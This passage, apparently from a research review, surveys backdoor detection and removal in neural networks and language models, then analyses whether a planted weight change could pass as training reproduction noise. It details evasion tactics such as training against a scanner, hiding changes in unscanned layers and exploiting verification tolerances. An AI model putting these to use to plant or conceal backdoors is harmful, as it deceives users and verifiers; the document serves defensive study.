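
Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models to compare them with. Its performance drops significantly on large, complex models. The main alternative in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

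An attacker can spread a backdoor across more weights in a large model, where many small adjustments can add up to a strong response to the trigger. A small model needs larger individual adjustments. The difficulty of the task also matters, because a network that needs all its capacity for its ordinary work has little capacity left for a backdoor, while a large network with an easy task has many weights that hardly affect its accuracy.

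Reese and colleagues did find that detection got worse as models got larger, with the data and the type of trigger held fixed. They caution that other factors changed too. A detector has more numbers to consider in a larger model, so it needs more example models to learn from, and backdoors seem easier to detect in some network designs than in others. Many widely used language models now have more than seven billion weights, and models of that size were among the gaps the team left for future research.

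High contest scores may also overstate how well the detectors work, because TrojAI normally included only backdoors that worked reliably. Its test team later examined some language models it had left out because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors of various kinds had perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in the official test set. On 12 of the weaker backdoors, their performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

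### Reading a trigger from the difference

These detectors estimate the probability that a model has a backdoor but don't identify the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights without running the suspect model or using any examples of backdoored models.

The experiments used small language models fine-tuned to name capital cities. Each question could include a wrong suggestion from the user, which the models learned to ignore. In the backdoored models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start made the model agree with the suggestion instead. Khilar also trained the models to answer correctly after decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger. A method that searched only for unusual opening phrases would often return a decoy.

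Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To react to a trigger, a model has to process at least one of the trigger's tokens differently from before, so the weight changes should affect that token more than others. The method measures this in three steps.

The method first subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's. The trusted model is a clean fine-tune of the same base model, so the subtraction removes most of what the two share. ΔW denotes this difference for one weight matrix.

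Next, it scores every token *k* in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it:

score(*k*) = average of ‖ΔW x(*k*)‖

Here x(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the matrix. Khilar obtained this list by running the base model, which the tester already trusts. The average covers the matrices of the same type in one layer. Suppose x is (1, 0) for one token and (0, 1) for another, and ΔW has a single row, (0, 0.1). The first token then scores 0 and the second 0.1, so the change affects only the second.

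The last step standardises each token's score against clean fine-tunes. The tester takes at least five of them, computes the same score for the difference between each pair, and notes the average μ(*k*) and the standard deviation s(*k*) for every token. The final score is

z(*k*) = (score(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / s(*k*)

Without this step the method fails, because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base model. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so about 61% of the variation in one could be predicted from the other. These high scores come from the geometry of the base model, not from a backdoor.

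For example, suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0, where clean pairs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its standardised score is 8. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" well above the common token, even though its raw score is lower. In a test on three triggers with the same weights and layers, the standardised score found all three and the raw score found none.

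The method repeats this for several of the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A tester can then run the model on likely phrases containing the word to confirm the backdoor.

Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method returned an exact piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Luck can't explain this, but the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, each planted in two or three separate training runs. Each model has fewer than half a billion weights, and all of them learned the same simple task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who knows how the score works can defeat it without weakening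 the backdoor.

It is unknown whether the method works on larger models. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, the raw score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not run the standardised version. A 2026 study that Khilar cites gives some reason for doubt. It tested weight-based detectors on adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model, and their AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

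The same scores can also show whether a model has any backdoor, if the tester flags models that score higher than every clean model used for comparison. The result depends on which clean models are chosen. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model. But the clean models did not have to be fine-tuned on the same task as the suspect model.

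### A trace that is not the mechanism

Khilar restored every weight the method scans to its value in the base model, but the backdoor still worked, with an attack success rate of 0.97.

The scan covers only some of the matrices in every other layer, so the rest of the model kept its changes. Khilar's further tests suggest that the backdoor is spread redundantly over the early layers. Restoring any four neighbouring layers did not stop it. To stop it in three models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

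Conversely, the scan still ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor had stopped working after further training. The trace therefore shows that fine-tuning affected a token differently from others, but it does not show that the model still misbehaves or which weights are responsible.

The recovered token can still help defend against the backdoor. For six triggers in SmolLM2, deleting the token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token cut the rate to 10%. This edit works even though restoring the scanned weights does not, presumably because it blocks the signal from the trigger instead of undoing particular changes. Deleting the token is easier and did not affect clean accuracy, but it has to be done wherever the model is used, whereas the edit is saved in the model file.

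### Planted edits and innocent fine-tuning

Khilar's models learned their backdoors from poisoned data, which changes weights throughout the trained layers. Editing weights directly can change far fewer of them. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) used gradients to choose a few weights to change in 18 language models with between 124 million and 31 billion weights. Some attempts did not produce a working backdoor.

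For six of the models, Tanveer compared the edited weights in detail with the originals. The test measures how far each row of a weight matrix moved and flags any row that moved more than three standard deviations above the average. It flagged rows in all six models, and the largest outlier in each was between 28 and 226 standard deviations above the average.

The most extreme case was Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion weights. The edit changed about 5,600 of them, or 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's at every position. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones would have revealed the edit immediately, even though comparing only these predictions would not.

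A diffuse change would be harder to find this way, because no row stands out if they all move by about the same amount. Tanveer tried to make edits less conspicuous, for instance by keeping every row below the threshold or by spreading the change over more rows, but none of the nine completed attempts produced the intended output. This suggests that hiding the edit makes this kind of attack less likely to work. Other attackers may do better, since Garg and colleagues planted working backdoors in image classifiers while limiting how much each weight could change.

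The larger problem is that innocent changes look similar. In three of the six models, the edited version did not produce the attacker's output when Tanveer tested it, yet its outliers were between 92 and 105 standard deviations above the average. Tanveer also compared three versions of one Llama model:

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Largest row outlier, in standard deviations | Weight matrices changed |
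|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from a direct edit | 20.4 | 3 |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | 14.6 | 196 |
| Fine-tuning without a backdoor | 14.1 | 196 |

The test flagged all three. The innocent version was trained on half as many examples as the poisoned one, yet its largest outlier was almost as extreme. A verifier who expects an exact copy of the original can treat any difference as tampering, but one who expects a fine-tuned model needs another way to distinguish weight changes caused by a backdoor from those caused by learning the task. Khilar's comparison with clean fine-tunes is one attempt at this.

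Tanveer also built a scanner, Neural Sentinel, that can work without the original weights. It inserts rare tokens into prompts and checks whether the model responds with something dangerous, such as a request to start a program. On 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean ones "suspicious".

The stronger label was reliable in this test, but the weaker one gave almost no information. The scanner did not judge any model to be clean. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so the results may be worse on new ones. The four successes came from recognisable requests in the models' outputs, and a backdoor with a subtler effect would be harder to recognise.

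### Attacks trained against a detector

Xu and colleagues, whose attack spreads a backdoor over many neurons, show how much a detector's success can depend on the attacker not trying to evade it. CLP, one of the defences they tested, examines only the weights. For every neuron, it calculates a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes, and removes the neurons with unusually high limits. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the attack success rate to below 10% for 9 of the 12 existing attacks.

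The Grond attack calculates nearly the same limit as the CLP defence after each round of training and replaces the weights of any neuron that exceeds it with the layer's average. Without this step, CLP cut the attack success rate from 98.6% to 4.0%, but with it the rate after CLP was still 87.9%. On InceptionNeXt, a newer network design, CLP failed even without this step.

Five trigger-inversion detectors did no better against Grond. Each was tested on 20 backdoored models at each of three poisoning rates. No detector identified more than five of the 20 at any poisoning rate, and two identified none.

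### Removal by fine-tuning or noise

A user who can't find a backdoor might still try to destroy it by changing the weights a little. Fine-tuning on clean data is the usual approach. Xu and colleagues tested it with about 500 clean images, alongside a stronger version called FT-SAM, which looks for weights that still work well after small disturbances and tends to shrink unusually large ones. The table shows the attack success rate for five kinds of trigger on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

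| Trigger | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100% | 44.0% | 2.8% |
| Second picture blended in (Blend) | 100% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 99.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pattern based on features of the target class (Narcissus) | 99.6% | 92.9% | 24.0% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 94.3% | 80.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated some backdoors but hardly affected others, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which happened. FT-SAM was much more reliable against the existing attacks, though it usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. It failed against Grond, which avoids the large weights that FT-SAM corrects.

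Fine-tuning can also fail to remove backdoors from language models. Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models for one pass through clean data, and the average attack success rate fell only from 100% to 99%. This may be because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

Adding random noise to a network's parameters is a cruder way to try to remove a backdoor. Xu and colleagues added noise only to the parameters of Grond's batch-normalization layers, which rescale the network's intermediate values. Noise of up to 0.5 in either direction cut accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3%, while the trigger's success rate rose slightly, from 98.0% to 99.7%. Hong and colleagues' hand-designed backdoors also survived added noise.

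Noise and brief fine-tuning work much better against backdoors that depend on exact values, such as the near-ties of Möller and colleagues and the backdoors that compression activates. With an ordinary trigger, the target output usually scores too far above the alternatives for a small random change in the weights to alter the result.

Rounding the weights had a stronger effect on Tanveer's edits. Three edited models had produced the attacker's exact output, but none did after their weights were rounded to 8 bits. Tanveer simulated the rounding instead of using the compression formats common in practice. Rounding is also not a general defense, because it can activate other backdoors.

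Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. The treatments in TrojAI made backdoors less effective, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

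## Whether a planted change could pass as training noise

To compare a suspect model with a clean relative, someone first has to have a clean relative. A verifier who repeats the declared training produces one, and can subtract its weights from the reported ones. If the trainer was honest, the difference is run-to-run noise. If the trainer also planted something, the difference is

r = e + p

Here r lists the differences for all the weights, e is the combined noise of the two runs, and p is the planted change. The Euclidean norm of r is the reproduction error. The verifier knows only r and has to judge whether p is zero.

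### Testing the total size

Suppose a model has N weights, and the noise in each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Random noise is almost at right angles to any fixed planted change, so the two add up as squares:

‖r‖² ≈ Nσ² + ‖p‖²

With a billion weights and a σ of 0.00001, the noise term is 0.1, so training noise alone has a Euclidean norm of √0.1, or about 0.316.

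With so many weights, this total hardly varies. The standard deviation of the squared norm is σ²√(2N), which is 0.0000045. If the verifier rejects anything more than three standard deviations above the average, a planted change reaches the limit when ‖p‖² is 0.0000134, which is a norm of about 0.0037. Spread evenly over the model, such a change moves each weight by only about 1% of the noise in it. (A change of exactly this size would cross the limit about half the time, so reliable detection takes a slightly larger one.)

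This only works if the verifier knows σ exactly. A verifier who knows it to within 10% has to accept a norm of up to 0.348 to avoid the risk of accusing honest trainers. The planted change can then reach √(0.121 − 0.1), or about 0.145, which is 40 times larger than when σ is known exactly and moves each weight by nearly half a standard deviation. The uncertainty arises because different chips, software and stages of training produce different amounts of noise. If σ were the same everywhere, one honest repetition would measure it almost perfectly.

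### Testing along a known direction

A verifier who knows which direction the planted change would take can ignore the noise in all the others. The noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.00001, so a planted change of 0.00003 reaches three standard deviations. That is about 120 times smaller than the smallest change the best size test can detect, and nearly 5,000 times smaller than the size test's limit with a 10% uncertainty. The uncertainty matters much less for this test, raising the threshold only to 0.000033.

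To work out the direction, the verifier needs to suspect both a trigger and the output it causes. The verifier can try many candidates, because the threshold rises slowly with their number. Testing one direction for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary of Khilar's main model would raise the threshold from 3 to about 5.4 standard deviations, or 0.000054, for the same overall rate of false alarms.

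The direction doesn't have to be exact either. Pawlak and colleagues found cosine similarities of at least 0.39 between the weight changes of backdoors of the same kind. With a guess that close, a defender could detect a planted change of about 0.00008. A random guess is useless because its cosine similarity with the right direction is typically about 1/32,000 in a billion dimensions, so the planted change would have to be nearly 1 to be detected.

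### Testing behaviour

If the verifier knows the trigger, running the model is easier than analysing its weights. Suppose a clean model gives the attacker's answer on 10% of triggered inputs and a backdoored model gives it on 95%. On ten triggered inputs, the backdoored model has a 99% chance of giving that answer at least eight times, while the clean model has less than a one in a million chance.

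A verifier who doesn't know the trigger can only compare ordinary behaviour, which the attacker tries to preserve. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write backdoors into three versions of a text classifier based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. After the edits, all three gave the attacker's label to every text containing the trigger, up from at most 1.64% of them before. In the two versions edited after ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on texts without the trigger fell from 94.79% to 94.50% and from 95.35% to 95.16%. If a verifier measured accuracy on 10,000 new texts, chance alone would shift the result by about 0.2 percentage points, so drops this small would not show that someone had edited the weights.

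Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and a tester would also have to recognise the bad output.

### Noise that is not independent

The figures for a billion weights are illustrations. Real noise is not independent across weights, and its size varies from weight to weight. Later training steps amplify an early rounding error in some directions and shrink it in others, so the noise is probably larger in some directions than in others. The table compares the example with an extreme case, in which noise with the same norm of 0.316 is confined to 100 directions and the planted change lies within those directions.

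| Test | Smallest detectable change, independent noise | Smallest detectable change, noise in 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size, noise level known exactly | 0.0037 | 0.21 |
| Size, noise level known to within 10% | 0.145 | 0.27 |
| Known direction | 0.00003 | 0.095 |

Knowing the direction helps far less in the second case, because the noise along it is about 3,000 times larger. But a verifier who had mapped the 100 directions would easily spot a planted change outside them, since honest training would never produce one. Mapping them would take at least 100 honest repetitions of the training.

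If some weights vary much more than others between honest training runs, they dominate the total difference and can hide a planted change in the others. A verifier can correct for this by dividing each weight's difference by its usual noise, but measuring that noise requires many training runs.

### Trainers who leave out the noise

In the size test, the planted change was added to honest noise, but a dishonest trainer doesn't have to include that noise. A trainer who can predict the verifier's result exactly, as Srivastava and colleagues could on a single type of GPU, could submit that result plus a planted change as large as the whole tolerance. In the example, this would raise the largest change the trainer could plant from 0.0037 to 0.316 when the verifier knows the noise level exactly.

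Rejecting suspiciously small errors would not prevent this, because the planted change brings the total error back up to the expected size. A trainer who can't predict the verifier's noise has less room for a planted change. If each run contributes half of the squared noise and the trainer removes only its own half, a change of about 0.22 still fits. If the noise were independent, a test along the right direction would easily expose any of these changes.

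A trainer could also train honestly many times and publish the run whose weights happen to lie furthest in the backdoor's direction. This achieves very little, because the best of a million runs typically lies 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, which is a change of 0.00005 in that direction.

A trainer has a similar choice in the rounding decisions that an auditor copies from them. About 25 decisions per step give about 34 million possible models, but if the decisions have independent effects, even the best combination moves the weights at most five standard deviations in the chosen direction. This is probably too little to plant a backdoor in one step, but the trainer could choose again at every step, and the effects might add up.

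Backdoors that enter through the random starting numbers, like those of Bogdanov and colleagues, need no room in the tolerance at all.

### Planted changes beside measured noise

Published experiments let us compare planted changes with training noise, although mostly in different networks. The closest match is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. When Garg and colleagues let each of its weights move by at most 0.005, the backdoor worked on 90.6% of triggered images. The network has about 270,000 weights, so the Euclidean norm of the change was at most 0.005 × √270,000, or about 2.6. They report that this norm was 4.2% of the norm of the original weights. Fang and colleagues measured a norm of 55.5 for their own trained ResNet-20, and 4.2% of that is 2.3.

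The table sets this change beside three other planted changes and the noise that other researchers measured.

| Change | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, one training step, ResNet-20 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Noise, whole run on another type of GPU | 1.1 | not reported |
| Noise, whole run with deterministic settings, ResNet-20 | 41 | 0.82 |
| Noise, whole run with ordinary settings, ResNet-20 | 68 | 2.1 |
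| Backdoor, diffuse change, ResNet-20 | at most 2.6 | 0.005 |
| Backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.51 | not reported |
| Backdoor, fine-tuning with a penalty on distance | 0.88 | not reported |
| Backdoor, one flipped bit | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |

A planted change could hardly pass as the noise from a single training step. The diffuse backdoor is more than 30 times larger than the noise in the Euclidean norm, but less than twice as large in the maximum norm, so a verifier who measured only the largest difference could easily miss it. Shrinking the change is also difficult. When each weight could change by at most 0.002, which limits the Euclidean norm to 1.04, the backdoor worked on only 18% of images.

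A small planted change could easily be hidden in the noise from a whole training run. Adding a change of 2.3 to noise of 41 raises the total to about 41.06, so the verifier would have to know the noise level to within about 0.2% to detect it. That precision may sometimes be possible. Fang and colleagues measured the distance between independently trained ResNet-20 networks as 71.47, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Independent noise in 270,000 weights would give a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the real distances varied about twice as much. Even with so little variation, a planted change would need a norm of about 9 to raise the distance three standard deviations above the average.

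The noise between types of GPU is the borderline case. Srivastava and colleagues report a mean norm of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.07 over ten pairs of models, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 1.31. If someone added the smallest fine-tuned backdoor, with a norm of 0.88, to ordinary noise, the total would be about 1.41, and the verifier would reject it. If the trainer could leave out the noise, that backdoor would pass, but the one with a norm of 1.51 would still fail. The noise and the backdoors were measured in different experiments, so these results might not hold in any one network.

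Verifiers don't always set the tolerance close to the noise. Fang and colleagues tested Proof-of-Learning with a normalised tolerance of 0.008, which for ResNet-20 is a distance of 0.57. They criticise an earlier attack on the protocol for assuming a tolerance of 0.1 on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-50 they trained on the same data, that tolerance would allow a distance of 5.8, or 13% of the norm of the weights.

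### Changes spread over many steps

A trainer could split a planted change that is too large for one step across many steps, because the verifier starts every segment from the trainer's own checkpoint. Fang and colleagues demonstrated the underlying weakness with false training logs in which each update was far smaller than the tolerance. Every step passed, even though nobody had done the training. They did not test a backdoor spread over otherwise real training.

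If a change of 2.3 is spread evenly over 100 training steps of the ResNet-20, each step contains a planted change of 0.023 beside noise of 0.07. This raises the error at each step to about 0.074, roughly 5% above the noise alone, so a verifier who knows the noise only to within 10% would accept every step.

The verifier can do better by adding up the lists of differences from all 100 steps and then measuring the norm of the sum. Independent noise partly cancels, so its norm grows only tenfold, to 0.7. The planted parts all point the same way and add up to 2.3, which brings the total to 2.4, more than three times what noise alone would produce.

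The advantage disappears if the change is spread over the whole run. Summed over 78,000 steps, the noise would have a norm of about 20, and the planted change would raise it by less than 1%. Both results assume that the noise is independent from step to step. They also ignore how training itself might undo part of the planted change or strengthen it.

### The same spread with different correlations

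An attacker could try to match more than the total size of training noise. For example, the planted differences could have the same histogram as the noise. But how the differences vary together can still reveal the change.

Two copies of a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns might differ by either +0.00001 or −0.00001 in every entry. The signs of these differences could be random, or every row could have the same pattern of signs or that pattern with every sign flipped. If plus and minus signs are equally common in both cases, the differences have the same histogram, maximum norm and Euclidean norm (0.01). But for an input of length 1, the random differences can change the layer's output by at most about 0.0006, while the patterned ones can change it by 0.01. The verifier can compute the maximum change without knowing the trigger.

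The second matrix has rank one, like the smallest changes that flip a network's answer. Scrambling its signs to make it look random would also destroy its effect. A less conspicuous pattern might still pass as noise. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues suggests that a weak enough pattern could escape every efficient test if ordinary training noise were as independent as their dither.

Differences that arise without tampering also have structure, so a pattern alone doesn't prove tampering. In a fully connected layer, the update from a batch is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per example, and errors in computing it may have some of the same structure. Khilar's clean fine-tunes also resembled one another, so the verifier has to compare the structure of r with that of several honest repetitions.

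Khilar's tests of deliberate evasion show how an attacker can match one measurement without matching the rest. In eight models, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the scan reads and filled those layers with random noise of a matching norm. The scan did not recover the trigger in any of the models, and every backdoor still had an attack success rate of 100%.

In another eight models, the attacker trained against the scan's score. The scan again failed on all of them, and neither the backdoor nor clean accuracy suffered. However, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual matrix in every model, and only the combined ranking had changed. A verifier who reported several candidates instead of one might have caught it, but with more false alarms. These experiments tested changes made by a complete fine-tuning, which are usually much larger than reproduction noise.

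### The nearest experiments

No one appears to have published an experiment that fits a planted weight change to measured reproduction noise and then checks whether a verifier accepts it. Seddik and colleagues came closest by comparing poisoned training steps with honest repetitions, but their attacker did not try to stay within the noise.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) examines a related deception, in which the trainer claims to have used a different batch of examples that would have produced nearly the same update. The forgeries' errors came closest to those from reproducing honest training when the forger replaced one example in 100 and part of the training arithmetic used a 16-bit format. They were then either similar in size or about ten times as large.

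In tests on a small digit classifier, errors were larger when the example to be replaced had a high loss, because no other example produced a similar update. This may make backdoors harder to disguise, since a poisoned example has a high loss until the model has learned the backdoor. The training steps that contribute most to the backdoor should therefore be the hardest to forge, but nobody appears to have tested this.

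*TAO* directly tests attacks against a numerical tolerance, but while a model is being used rather than trained. The attackers altered intermediate results to try to change the model's output while staying within the allowed error. With tolerances set from errors measured on four types of GPU, no attack succeeded, even when the tolerances were tripled, and the check rejected no honest results. Tolerances based on the worst possible rounding error were 100 to 1,000 times looser for language models and other transformers, and they let up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeed.

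This suggests that tolerances close to the measured noise leave an attacker little room to make changes undetected. It is weaker evidence about training, where a small error can grow over thousands of later steps.

An older experiment had the opposite result. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, studied training shared among 51 computers, each with its own part of the data. After every round, a server combined their weights using one of three defences designed to limit the influence of outliers. Twelve of the computers were dishonest and kept each weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the average, which they estimated from the results of their own honest training. The backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6%.

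The most successful attack was against a defence called Krum, which adopts the weights of the computer whose weights are closest to those of its neighbours. The network had about a million weights, so if each weight on an honest computer typically differs from the average by one standard deviation, the full set lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the average in Euclidean distance. The dishonest computers' weights were at most 200 standard deviations from their own estimate of the average. They looked more typical than the honest computers' weights because they left out most of the noise.

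The spread in this experiment came from differences in the data and was probably much larger than rounding noise. The server also had no way to repeat anyone's training. Although the dishonest computers matched the spread, all twelve submitted exactly the same weights, so a simple comparison would have shown that they were not independent.
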